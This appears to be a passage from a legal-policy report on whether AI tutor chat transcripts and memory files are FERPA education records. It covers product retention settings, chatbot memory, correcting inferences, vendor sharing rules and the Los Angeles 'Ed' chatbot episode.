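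### A right to ask and a duty to tell

Parents have to ask to see a record, and the Department's March 2025 letter acknowledged that FERPA "does not provide an affirmative obligation for schools to inform parents" about what is in it. The ACLU's *Reaffirming Privacy Obligations While Facing New Challenges* reads the law the same way, except that schools must send parents a few annual notices about school policies.

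The federal government has since demanded, among other things, a written assurance that California would allow districts to use "pro-parental notification approaches". California calls this a new duty to disclose. As worded, the assurance would commit the state only to letting districts notify parents, not to requiring it, but the Department did not define the phrase and was threatening to cut off the state's funding.

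The Justice Department went further on September 1, 2026, when it sued the public school district in Kansas City, Kansas. The district's guideline lets a student ask to keep parents out of the planning meeting, and officials decide each request individually. FERPA prohibits policies that "effectively prevent" parents from inspecting records, and the department argues that concealment, or even "lack of notice", can have that effect. It compares this to the rule against charging for copies when the fee would keep a parent from seeing the record. It calls a plan "de facto inaccessible" when staff deliberately exclude a parent from the meetings where they make it, then file it without the parent's knowledge. The Lawrence Times' *Justice Department sues Kansas City, Kansas, Public Schools over transgender policies* (2026) reports a district spokesperson's statement that the district complies fully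 with FERPA.

The argument has some force against deliberate concealment, because parents can't ask for a document that a school has hidden from them. But if lack of notice were enough by itself, the right to inspect would become a duty to notify, since schools keep many records that parents have never heard of, such as the tutor's memory file. A district doesn't deny parents access to that file merely by not mentioning it, but telling students that their parents will never see their chats would be closer to the conduct alleged in Kansas.

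A dispute in Maryland doesn't depend on this theory. The U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Cracks Down on School Districts Secretly “Transitioning” Students*, a July 2026 announcement, describes a couple in Anne Arundel County who received a school email that used male pronouns for their daughter. When they asked administrators about it, the assistant principal refused to turn over her records. The district classified such information as confidential medical information. If that account is accurate, the school denied parents' request for education records, which is an ordinary FERPA violation. A district would run the same risk if it withheld a safety alert from the girl's parents by calling it confidential counseling material. In the same announcement, the Department gave Ann Arbor, Michigan, until August 10 to justify keeping gender identity records in a separate filing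 system.

The Kansas suit also relies on the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), a separate federal law. The PPRA bars schools from requiring a student, without a parent's written consent, to take part in a survey, analysis or evaluation that reveals certain sensitive information, including psychological problems in the family. The Justice Department says a child would see a planning meeting with several school employees as compulsory. The girl volunteered her remark, so the PPRA probably doesn't apply to it. A school would find it harder to defend a required tutor that asked students how things were at home.

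### What the Constitution adds

The Constitution may give parents broader rights than FERPA does. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, parents and teachers challenged California policies against telling parents about a child's gender transition at school without the child's consent. A trial judge ruled for them, but the Ninth Circuit put his order on hold. In March 2026 the Supreme Court lifted that hold for the parents. *School Districts on Notice* (2026), an article by the law firm Husch Blackwell in Illinois Lawyer Now, explains that the Court thought the parents were likely to win on two grounds, their religious freedom and their right to direct their children's upbringing. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. Education Week quotes Kagan's objection that the case "raises tricky questions" and needed more explanation than the majority gave.

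*Mirabelli* has limited relevance to chat logs. It is an interim ruling about the Constitution, and it doesn't settle what FERPA means by an education record. Parents who couldn't get the transcript of a tutoring chat about fractions would struggle to show that the school had interfered with their religion or their authority over their child. Parents would have a better argument if a district had a policy of hiding chats in which students discussed their gender identity.

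The U.S. Department of Education nevertheless uses *Mirabelli* in its FERPA enforcement. In July 2026 it asked California and Washington how they would change their policies in light of *Mirabelli* and *City of Huntington Beach v. Newsom*, a June decision in which the Ninth Circuit relied on *Mirabelli*.

Courts have not turned these rulings into a general duty to notify. In September 2026 a California judge said that the Chino Valley school district could disclose a student's gender identity to parents who ask. But LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student's gender identity* (2026) reports that the judge refused to lift an injunction against the district's policy requiring employees to notify parents. More federal action is likely. The Justice Department has released a legal opinion on disclosing records to parents under FERPA, and AASA, the superintendents' association,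 titled its account *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*.

### The planned FERPA rule

New regulations could define "maintained," but the Department has been slow to propose any. Its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, a list of the rules it expects to work on, gave January 2026 as the target. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025), the Department planned to clarify the definition of an education record, update the rules on releasing identifying information without consent, and address warrants, subpoenas and the handling of complaints.

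The agenda released on July 4, 2026, gave September instead. According to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), a law firm alert, the planned changes cover disclosures to third-party vendors as well as the definition. The Department doesn't appear to have published a proposal by early December 2026. Nixon Peabody warns that agenda dates are often aspirational, and the U.S. Department of Education's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* doesn't mention FERPA.

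Nixon Peabody also thinks the proposal might let parents sue schools. That would be difficult to reconcile with the *Gonzaga* ruling.

The Department doesn't appear to have issued any guidance on AI chat logs either. The U.S. Department of Education's *SPPO Guidance List* (2025), last updated in June 2025, features general guides to FERPA and the PPRA. A district that receives a request for a tutoring transcript now has to rely on the statute, the email cases and the government's statements about support plans.

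### Whether her parents may read the remark about the divorce

In a custody dispute, both parents might want to know what their 12-year-old daughter told an AI tutor about staying at her father's. If the transcript is an education record, they may read it. FERPA has no exception for what a child says in confidence, and the district couldn't black out the sentence to spare her embarrassment. The parents' divorce wouldn't change this unless a court order, state law or other binding document specifically took away a parent's rights.

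If the transcript is not an education record, as the Nevada footnote suggests, FERPA gives the parents no right to read it, though it doesn't stop the district from showing it to them. They might still find the remark in a counselor's case file. LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw FERPA at the Department for 21 years, told Chalkbeat in *Schools must share child gender identity info with parents* (2025) that school counseling records are education records. The parents would therefore have a right to read a case file that quoted the safety alert.

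Rooker also said that schools don't have to reveal information that isn't in a written record. If the girl had told her teacher in the hallway about the divorce, her parents would probably have had nothing to inspect. A tutoring program records such remarks automatically, whereas a support plan exists only because adults decided to write one.

The best argument for letting parents read chat transcripts is that somebody outside the school should be able to check what the product says to children. The teacher may see only a software-generated summary. The transcript would show whether the tutor explained common denominators correctly, and how it responded when a child brought up her parents' divorce. Parents also need the transcript to challenge what the memory file records about their daughter. They cannot sue under FERPA, so reading the transcript is one of the few checks they have.

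The argument for confidentiality is that students who expect their parents to read everything may stop asking for help. California made a similar argument in *Mirabelli*, where its lawyers said that students had disclosed their gender identity "relying on existing statutory and regulatory protections" (Education Week, 2026). What students tell a tutor is less sensitive, but they may still be less willing to admit that they skipped their homework or don't understand fractions. Whether students would hold back in this way is an empirical question that a court can't settle by reading FERPA.

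The argument is strongest when a child tells the tutor that a parent hits her. None of FERPA's exclusions obviously covers that transcript. If it is an education record, a district that wanted to keep it from that parent would need a court order or another law that removed the parent's right to see it.

Parents have a stronger claim to see the tutor's replies and the software's conclusions than to read everything their daughter said about home, but FERPA doesn't let a district divide her record that way. A district may give students rights of their own, such as letting the girl read her log, but it can't reduce her parents' rights to do so. It can choose a product that stores less and tell students, before they start typing, who may read their chats. If it promises students that their parents will never see their chats, it may have to break that promise when a parent asks to see them.

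## What education chatbots store, remember and delete

How much a chatbot keeps about a student depends on the product and on settings that the school's administrator may never have checked. Khan Academy's tutor may delete a chat after a year but keep its summary of the chat for as long as the student has an account. After a student deletes a chat with Google's chatbot, the school can still have a copy that the student can't see. These settings determine what parents would find if they asked to see the records. A court deciding whether a school had "maintained" a chat would probably consider who chose them.

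### What five products keep

Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, is the real product closest to the tutor in the fractions example. Google includes its Gemini chatbot in school accounts, and Microsoft offers Copilot Chat to students aged 13 and over. ChatGPT Edu is OpenAI's version for educational institutions, and *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* describes what their administrators can do. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* describes a product with no student accounts, although teachers may write about students when they use it. The companies often revise their terms and leave many help pages undated. The table gives the terms as they stood in 2026.

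| Product | How long chats last | Who else can read them | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Up to 365 days after the chat ends; up to 2 years for flagged chats | Teachers and linked parents, in full; district administrators, in summary | A parent or school can ask for a student's chats to go sooner |
| Gemini for Education | 18 months by default; an administrator can choose 3 or 36 months, or turn history off | Administrators, through an archive called Vault | Erases the chat, or only hides it from the student if a Vault rule applies |
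| Microsoft Copilot | As long as the school's retention policy sets | Administrators, through compliance searches | Closing a chat hides it; a legal hold stops permanent deletion |
| ChatGPT Edu | The institution decides; it can be indefinite | Administrators, where the institution's setup allows it | Removes the chat within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude for Teachers | Until the teacher or district deletes them | The district, if it has its own organization account and turns on a compliance tool | Erases the chat; if a district leaves, Anthropic deletes its copies within 30 days |

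Khanmigo gives teachers and families the most access. Khan Academy says a teacher can click on a student's name on the class roster to read every conversation in the chat history, and gets an email when the moderation system flags one. A parent with a linked account can also see full transcripts, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?*, though the company doesn't store pictures the child uploads. If the girl's tutor were Khanmigo, her mother could read the fractions session, including the remark about the divorce, without making a FERPA request. She might need the law to see anything the company still held but no longer showed her, such as a flagged chat between one and two years old.

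In Gemini, an administrator's choices can override a student's. Even with history off, Google saves chats for up to 72 hours, as Google's *Pre-configure Gemini app conversation history admin settings before they take effect* (2025) explains. Google (2026) announced in June that Vault's retention rules and legal holds now covered Gemini, including in its education editions. A school can set a rule to keep chats for one to 36,500 days, or indefinitely, according to Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault*. If a student deletes a chat that the rule covers, it disappears only from her view. The same rule applies to temporary chats, which Gemini otherwise doesn't log, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. In these cases, Google shows students a notice that administrators might still see their activity.

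Microsoft stores Copilot messages in Exchange mailboxes, much like the emails in the court cases, so a district that uses Copilot could rely on the email rulings more directly than one that uses Khanmigo. The comparison is imperfect because a student's chats would all be in her own mailbox, where an administrator could easily find them. Copilot discards temporary chats but leaves compliance records that investigators can still search, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot’s Temporary Chat*.

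Until late May 2026, OpenAI's privacy terms for organizations stated that only end users could view their conversations. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, then recorded new terms that let administrators view, export and delete users' conversations and control how long the workspace keeps its data. Not all institutions use these powers. The University of Colorado Boulder tells users in its *ChatGPT Edu* notice that it cannot see individual conversations, though it collects data about who uses the service.

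The companies also differ on whether their own staff may read chats. Google promises that human reviewers won't read chats on its education editions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers*, which covers a separate version of ChatGPT for school staff, allows authorized employees to open conversations for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. Outside contractors may also review them for abuse.

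### How a chatbot remembers a student

A language model does not remember a student between sessions. Its weights stay the same whether it has helped her once or a hundred times, so a product that seems to remember her has saved some text elsewhere and shows it to the model again. A typical system works like this:

1. During or after a chat, software picks out facts worth keeping or writes a summary.
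2. It stores these notes in a database under the student's account, outside the model and often apart from the transcript.
3. When she comes back, the software selects the notes that look relevant to the new session.
4. It adds them to the prompt, which is the text the model receives along with her question. The model then replies as though it had met her before.

The programmer Willison (2024) found that ChatGPT's first memory feature worked very simply. OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio", and whatever the model wrote with it appeared in the text it received in later conversations. Users could see the list of notes and delete them one at a time.

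OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a more elaborate system, which the company released first to personal Plus and Pro subscribers. A background process draws on many past chats and keeps revising a profile of the user. For example, it can change a note about a planned July trip to the past tense once the trip is over. The profile can also include things the user never said, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* warns that a wrong assumption is harder to notice than a wrong fact the user supplied.

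School products differ in what they remember. Khanmigo's "User Insights" include chat summaries and the student's interests, and Khan Academy may keep them until someone deletes the account. ChatGPT users can turn off their own memory, and a workspace owner can control it for everyone in the workspace. Whether turning memory off also deletes saved memories depends on the version. In ChatGPT Business, turning it off for a workspace deletes members' saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business version)*. As of March 2026, Google did not offer Personal Intelligence, which personalizes Gemini's replies using past chats and connected apps, on school accounts or to anyone under 18. Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so it can't build a memory from a student's own sessions.

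### Whether a memory file is a better candidate than a transcript

In most respects, a memory file fits the definition of an education record better than a transcript does. The transcript is mostly about fractions, and a court might call it classwork. The memory file leaves out most of the fractions and keeps the software's inferences about the girl, so it would be hard to argue that the file isn't about her.

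The summary may also last longer than the chat. Khan Academy doesn't treat accounts in an active district subscription as inactive, so a summary of the girl's session at 12 could still exist when she finishes high school, years after the company deleted the chat. The district would have to request deletion to prevent that. A summary with no expiry date is closer to the permanent secure database Justice Kennedy described than a chat kept for a year is.

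The file also affects how the software teaches her. If it records that she has trouble with common denominators, the tutor may begin the next session with them. Choosing the next practice problem is a minor example of the decisions about a student's life that the Nevada dissent stressed, but the software makes this choice repeatedly, and the file can change which problem it chooses.

Both records are hard to classify as education records under the Nevada majority's intent test. Software automatically saved the note about the divorce, and no school official put it in a designated place. Teachers may not know it exists. The district's lawyer might also argue that a file the software keeps rewriting is too unstable to be an institutional record, although a grade book also changes all year.

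The memory setting could help the parents here. Every product in the table stores chats in some form, but a tutor can work without using information from a student's earlier sessions. A district that turned memory on, or considered the setting and left it on, decided to keep information about each student for use in teaching her. That looks more intentional than buying a tutor that happens to save chats.

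Some products may not create a separate memory file. A tutor could instead search the student's old transcripts at the start of each session and copy useful passages into the prompt. Those passages would have the same status as the transcripts they came from, and once the transcripts were deleted, no memory would be left to inspect.

### Reading and correcting a wrong inference

Suppose the memory file says the girl is anxious about math. She never said so, but the software inferred it from the session in which she answered 2/5 and explained her missing homework. Suppose also that the file is an education record and her parents want the note corrected.

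The school may have trouble finding out exactly what the file contains. ChatGPT shows users a memory summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may leave out details, including ones OpenAI considers unsuitable. If a school product worked the same way, printing the summary for parents would not be enough, because FERPA gives them a right to inspect the record itself. The school would have to get the stored notes from the product's vendor.

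Under the student data agreement that OpenAI (2025) offers schools, the company has up to 45 days to answer a school's request to view or correct a student's data, or less if state law sets a shorter period for the school. If OpenAI took the full 45 days, the school would miss its own 45-day deadline, which starts when a parent asks.

It is also unclear whether the agreement covers the software's inference about the girl. The agreement defines student data as identifying information and materials that the school provides or the company collects, including anything a user types, and an inference does not clearly fit that definition. Another clause extends the agreement to "modifications or additions" to student data, which probably includes the inference, but a school would be safer with a contract that mentioned inferences directly.

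If the school agrees that the note is wrong, someone has to remove it from more than one place. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check any other sources. Deleting the chat alone can leave the memory in place, and ChatGPT might draw the same conclusion again from a chat that remains. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up and doesn't delete the source.

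The girl's parents might not want the chat deleted, because the transcript is their best evidence of how the software went wrong. A better tutoring program would let the school correct the note and mark the old session so that the software stopped using it.

The school might instead refuse to change the note by arguing that it is a judgment. The Education Department has long held that parents can use FERPA's amendment process to fix an incorrectly recorded grade, but not to argue that the student deserved a better one. A note that the girl's parents are divorced is a factual claim that someone can check. "Anxious about math" reads more like a teacher's opinion, but no teacher formed it. Schools get deference on such opinions because educators have exercised professional judgment, so it's hard to see why that deference should protect a guess that no educator has reviewed.

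If the parents lost at a hearing, they could still add a written statement to the record. Anyone who opened a paper file would see the statement next to the disputed entry. A memory file is usually processed by the model instead, so the software would have to include the statement in the prompt whenever it included the note. Otherwise the tutor would keep treating the girl as anxious without taking her parents' objection into account.

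### Who provided the account

If the girl uses a district account, the school has an agreement with the company and can ask it to produce or delete her data. Under its agreement, OpenAI refers a parent who contacts it back to the school. Because the company holds the log for the school, the main question is whether the school has maintained it, and courts disagree about that.

When a teacher introduces a tool without approval, it is less clear whether anyone holds the log for the school. Claude for Teachers drew public attention to this problem in July 2026. Langreo (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*, reported that individual teachers could sign up for the product themselves and that it would be free for at least a year. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center objected that Anthropic was encouraging teachers to "upload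 student rosters, diagnostic data, and attendance."

Anthropic has updated its launch announcement, *Claude for Teachers*, twice. On July 21 it added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product. On August 28 it replaced its examples of analyzing student data with de-identified ones and stated that using identifiable student information "requires authorization from the school or district." It also opened a version that schools and districts can set up themselves. Under Anthropic's terms, teachers with individual accounts must now leave out identifiable student information unless the school or district has authorized them to decide whether to include it.

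The clarification is consistent with FERPA. A teacher who pastes a student's grades into a chatbot is giving part of an education record to an outside company. FERPA's conditions for sharing records with vendors include control over how the vendor uses them, and a teacher acting alone can't easily secure that control. *Claude for Teachers is free for a year but I have questions*, from the Texas educational technology association TCEA, advises teachers to check with their district before signing up and suggests trying the product with fictional names or properly de-identified examples.

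Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), dated January 1, a teacher who signs up for ChatGPT for Teachers guarantees that the school has given all the necessary authorizations. This guarantee may protect OpenAI in a dispute, but it can't replace an authorization that the school never gave.

The same terms allow the school to take control of a teacher's account later and read its contents. Until then, the school may be responsible for an improper disclosure but have no direct way to retrieve the chats when a parent asks for them. Whether the chats are education records during that period is uncertain, because the teacher works for the school but may not have had authority to choose a company to keep school records. After the takeover, the chats would be in a workspace the school controls, and a parent would have a stronger claim to see them.

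Sometimes a teacher tells students to sign up for a chatbot on their own. The company then gets the students' words directly from them, and the school has no account to search. A parent would struggle to show that the company was acting for the school unless the company sent the students' work back to the teacher.

FERPA doesn't cover a student's personal account at home, even if the student uses it for homework, but parents may still have some control. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced in August that users who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18, would automatically get a version with extra protections and parental controls. A parent with a linked account can manage some memory settings, but OpenAI offers these controls voluntarily, and FERPA gives parents no right to them. If the student prints a chat from home and hands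 it in, the school's copy could become an education record, but FERPA still wouldn't cover the original.

A student may use a school account and a personal one on the same laptop, and OpenAI keeps the chats in each separate. However, if a user manages an account alone and an organization later claims its email domain, administrators may gain access to the account's data. A school could therefore gain access to chats that a student wrote before it controlled the account, if the student had signed up with a school email address.

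### When a court suspends deletion

A court can order a company to keep chats it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. OpenAI usually removed deleted chats within 30 days, but on May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered it to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, even when users had asked it to delete them. The Times and other publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

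The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, but OpenAI told customers that it didn't affect ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise. It also covered companies whose software used OpenAI's models through its API, unless OpenAI had agreed to retain none of their data. OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT for Teachers until that November. Its duty to keep saving new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though it still had to keep some of what it had already saved.

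OpenAI therefore kept its deletion promise to a college student who deleted a chat from an Edu account that summer, but not to a high school student who deleted one from a personal account. The API rule may have mattered more to schools. If a tutoring company sent students' messages to an OpenAI model without a no-retention agreement, it could have deleted its own copies on schedule and truthfully told the district it had done so, while OpenAI still had the text. A district that wants to know whether a chat is gone has to ask about both the tutoring company and the model provider.

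The exemption for ChatGPT Edu applied only to that order, and another court could treat an education product differently. Under its May 2026 wording, OpenAI can also keep deleted conversations longer when the law requires it or when reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

FERPA's regulations also forbid a school to destroy education records while a parent's request to inspect them is outstanding. Suppose the girl used Khanmigo, her transcript was an education record, and her father asked for it 360 days after the session. Khan Academy could delete the chat five days later, well before the school had to reply. The school would have to get the transcript or stop the deletion before then, and an administrator who didn't know about the 365-day limit could break the rule by failing to act.

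## When a vendor acts for the school, in the case of Los Angeles's chatbot Ed

A district can produce or delete a student's chats only if the company holding them does what the district asks. In June 2024, AllHere furloughed most of its staff, three months after launching a chatbot named Ed for the Los Angeles Unified School District. A former engineer had already warned the district that Ed was sending students' personal information to other companies and to servers abroad. No court or agency appears to have published a finding on that warning. The case still helps explain when FERPA lets a school share records with a vendor, and when students' chats on a vendor's system count as the school's records.

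### What Ed did and what data it used

The Los Angeles school board approved the $6.2 million contract with AllHere in mid-2023. AllHere was a small Boston company that mainly sent families automated text messages about attendance. It had little or no experience with AI, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026). Superintendent Alberto Carvalho introduced Ed, an animated sun, on March 20, 2024, and said that 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately. Only a few schools ended up trying it, each with a sample of students and parents, so there may be few real chats.

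Ed was more of an assistant than a tutor. A parent could ask what grade a child had in math, and Ed would look it up using data the district already held. Keierleber (2024) reported in *Whistleblower* that the contract called for Ed to connect to Welligent, which tracks special education services, and to the district's central student database for attendance, grades, test results, demographics and parents' contact details. The district later said that AllHere had no direct link to the central database and that the district processed the data internally before passing it on. Either way, information from education records reached AllHere's product.

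The contract required AllHere to follow the district's information security policies. It also required that the chatbot be trained to notice sensitive information and discourage families from typing it. The district said AllHere needed its written consent to store student data outside the United States.

### What the former engineer alleged

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. He said that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when the question didn't call for it. In his example, a mother with ten children asks about her youngest son's class schedule, and Ed processes data about all ten to answer her (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*). He also said that Ed shared prompts unnecessarily with other companies, which logged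 the data, and that seven out of eight requests went to servers in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Australia.

Whiteley gave the news site The 74 source code that showed prompts going to foreign servers through a Microsoft AI service connected to ChatGPT. In response to "Hello," the chatbot gave a student's grades and progress toward graduation. The code makes his account more credible, but it shows how the system was set up and doesn't establish how many real students' data went abroad or what the other companies kept.

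The Los Angeles Times (2024) carried a statement that such conduct would violate AllHere's contract. That may depend on how the servers handled the data, because the restriction the district quoted was on storing data abroad. A server in Sweden stores a prompt if it logs it, but may not if it discards the prompt after answering.

No published investigation has confirmed Whiteley's allegations, though they may well be true. Some later accounts treat them as settled. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, for example, states that the startup "ultimately misused student data."

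### The collapse, the fraud charges and the investigations

The district says it switched Ed off on June 14, 2024, the date of AllHere's furlough notice. The district's reason, according to LA School Report, was that AllHere had no staff available to supervise the chatbot. The district had paid about $3 million by then. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) connects all three charges to an alleged scheme to deceive investors about AllHere's finances, not to stolen student data. She pleaded not guilty. The two sides postponed hearings three times in 2025 while discussing how to resolve the case, and Keierleber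 and Moore found no further activity in the court file as of March 2026.

A separate federal investigation concerns how AllHere got the contract. In February 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office and the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant who had helped sell Ed to the district. *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*, a Los Angeles Times report carried by Government Technology, cited sources who said the searches related to financial issues. Education Week (2026) reported that at least one person involved in AllHere's dealings was cooperating with prosecutors. Carvalho denied wrongdoing and resigned on June 21. The authorities had not accused him of any crime, according to the Associated Press's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026).

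The inquiries into student data have produced less. Investigators from the district inspector general's office interviewed Whiteley on July 2, 2024, but its reports for 2024 and 2025 don't mention AllHere. Carvalho promised a task force and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), expected it to take about three months. The task force had released no findings by March 2026, and it appears to have released none since.

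### The four conditions for sharing records with a vendor

FERPA lets a school share education records without consent with school officials who have a legitimate educational interest in them. The U.S. Department of Education (2008) amended its regulations that December to let contractors qualify as school officials. Schools were already treating them that way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?*, which mentions bus companies, cafeteria operators and technology providers.

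The Congressional Research Service lists four conditions for an outside company, drawn from the rule at 34 CFR 99.31(a)(1)(i) and related provisions:

1. The company performs a service or function for which the school would otherwise use employees.
2. It is under the school's direct control in how it uses and maintains the records.
3. The school has determined that it has a legitimate educational interest in them.
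4. It follows the limits on use and redisclosure in 34 CFR 99.33.

An AI tutor easily meets the first condition, because a school would otherwise have a teacher or an aide do the tutoring. Ed probably met it too, since school staff answer questions about grades and attendance. Many tutoring companies send each prompt to a separate company that runs the language model. That model provider can also meet the condition, because producing the tutor's replies is part of the same function. But keeping the prompts to improve a product for other customers would not be work the school had outsourced.

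Direct control is harder to demonstrate. Under the Department's guidance, a contract can establish it, and sometimes a product's terms of service can too. By that standard, Los Angeles had considerable control over AllHere. But Whiteley said that the district had not audited its vendors enough and that nobody answered his warnings until after he spoke to the press. If he is right, the district had the right to give AllHere instructions but no reliable way of knowing whether the company followed them.

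I doubt that a vendor's breach of contract alone shows that the school lacked direct control. If it did, every breach would make the school's original decision to share the records unlawful. A district would have a weaker claim to direct control if it had never found out which company ran the model. For the fractions tutor, the district should know who the model provider is, how long it keeps prompts and whether it must delete them when the district asks. The district usually has no contract with the model provider, so it has to require the tutoring company to impose those terms.

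The third condition limits how much a vendor may see. Under the Department's guidance, a school official has a legitimate educational interest in a record if they need to review it to do their job. Schools must publish their criteria for this interest in an annual notice to parents and use reasonable methods to keep officials out of records they don't need. If Ed used ten children's data to answer a question about one child's schedule, AllHere probably had no legitimate educational interest in the other nine children's data.

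An AI tutor can create the same problem on a smaller scale. To help the girl with 1/2 plus 1/3, the model needs her question and perhaps a note that she has trouble with common denominators, but not her disability file, her brother's grades, or the note about her parents' divorce. If the software adds the whole memory file to every prompt, the model provider receives the note about the divorce with each one.

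The limits in 99.33 matter most when a tutoring company uses someone else's model. The company may use the records only for the purpose the school shared them for, and it generally can't pass them on without consent. However, a school may share records on the understanding that the company will disclose them further on the school's behalf, if each further disclosure also fits a FERPA exception. The model provider would usually meet that requirement by qualifying as a school official too, under the same four conditions.

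AllHere's use of a Microsoft service therefore didn't necessarily violate FERPA. Whether it did depends on whether the district had agreed to it and what Microsoft was allowed to do with the prompts, and the public reporting doesn't settle either point. The district's own policy was stricter. A 2017 bulletin barred contractors from disclosing information to other parties without parental consent, and the passage Keierleber described made no exception for subcontractors that help deliver the service.

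None of the four conditions restricts where a server is located. If Ed's prompts went to Japan, that could breach the contract without violating FERPA.

A tutoring company can avoid some of these problems by removing identifying information before it sends the prompt. The model doesn't need the girl's name, school or account number to explain why 2/5 is wrong. But students type names and other personal details into chats, and a filter may miss them. Ed apparently added personal information to prompts that contained none.

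### Chats that go straight to the vendor

The school official exception applies when a school discloses identifying information "from an education record," in the words of the regulation, which EdLaw reproduces. When the girl types that 1/2 plus 1/3 is 2/5, the school discloses nothing, because her words go directly from her laptop to the tutoring company's server and nobody at the school has seen them.

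The company's lawyer could therefore argue that the limits on use and redisclosure don't apply to what she typed. FERPA would then protect the class roster the district uploaded, but only the contract and other laws could protect her remark about the divorce. That would be an odd result, since the remark is more sensitive than the roster.

But FERPA's definition of an education record also covers material that a party acting for the school maintains, so a chat stored for the district can qualify even though the school never had a copy. The company would then need consent or an exception to share the chat with anyone else, just as the school would.

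Neither the statute nor the regulations define "acting for." In *Owasso*, Justice Kennedy wrote that the phrase suggests agents of the school, such as teachers and administrators. The 2008 rule allows a school to treat a contractor, such as a tutoring company, much like an employee when the contractor does the school's work under the school's control. Those conditions are a sensible test of whether the company is acting for the school when it stores chats.

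On that approach, the company is probably acting for the school if the district chose the product, created the accounts and assigned the work, and if the contract lets the district retrieve and delete the logs and bars the company from using them for its own purposes. The argument is much weaker if the company decides what to do with the logs. A company could also hold some data for the school, perhaps including the girl's transcript, and other data for itself, such as a count of how often the servers crashed.

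There is a strong argument that Ed's chats would have been records held for the school, because AllHere was working as a consultant to build a product that the district owned. If AllHere let other companies log students' data, it would be perverse to conclude that it had therefore stopped acting for the district and escaped FERPA's limits. Whether it was acting for the district is better judged by what the district hired it to do.

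A Nevada court could accept all this and still find that the district had never taken intentional steps to make the chats institutional records.

Some of the log may be protected even then. Ed allegedly responded to "Hello" with a student's grades, so a saved copy of that exchange would contain information from records the district had shared. The limits in 99.33 would apply to the grades whether or not the student's greeting was part of an education record. The fractions tutor's log could also contain information from school records if the software added the girl's latest test score to her question. To treat her words differently from the school's data, the company would have to separate the two, and in practice it would be simpler to protect the whole log.

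### What the 2014 guidance covers

The U.S. Department of Education's main guidance on this subject is *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services*, which the department's website lists as last updated in February 2014. According to The IT Law Wiki, it covers software, apps and websites from outside companies that students or parents use as part of a school activity, including tools for completing homework or following a student's progress. That description fits an AI tutor the district provides. The guidance doesn't cover online services that students use in their personal lives.

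The guidance applies the school official exception to online services, though neither the statute nor the regulations mention them explicitly. It also bars a company that receives records this way from selling them or using them for another purpose, with few exceptions. A court could disagree with the Department's interpretation, but districts have relied on it for more than a decade.

Its treatment of metadata, such as the four minutes the girl spent on one problem, is the most relevant part for chats. A company may share such data without consent once it has removed everything that identifies a student. The software created this data while the girl was working, so it didn't come from the school. If the company still has to remove identifying details before sharing it, the Department seems to accept that FERPA can protect data created inside a vendor's system.

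If the time a student spends on a problem can be protected, what she writes about it presumably can be too. The guidance therefore supports treating the transcript as a record that the company holds for the school. This support is indirect because the metadata passage covers when a company may share data, not when a stored message counts as "maintained."

A tutoring company might be able to give a model provider the record of the four minutes spent on a problem after removing only the account number, but that would not be enough for a transcript in which the girl had named herself, her school and her teacher.

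### Who has the logs when the company fails

After AllHere furloughed its staff, the district said student data in Ed would keep the same privacy and security protections whatever happened to the company. The contract may well have required that, but someone still had to carry out its terms. If AllHere had nobody left to supervise the chatbot, it may also have had nobody to export the logs, delete them or ask Microsoft what it had kept.

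*An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024) raised the problem a month after the shutdown. No public account appears to explain where Ed's logs ended up. They could have been on AllHere's servers, in its rented cloud storage, or in another company's records of the prompts. The district's ownership of Ed doesn't show where the logs went, because a district can own a chatbot without having a copy of every conversation.

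Whether the logs are education records could also matter to a buyer. The district said in June 2024 that several companies were interested in acquiring AllHere. If AllHere held the logs as education records for the district, giving them to a buyer would be a further disclosure that needed consent or an exception. If the logs were AllHere's own business records, FERPA would not prevent the transfer, though the contract or another law might.

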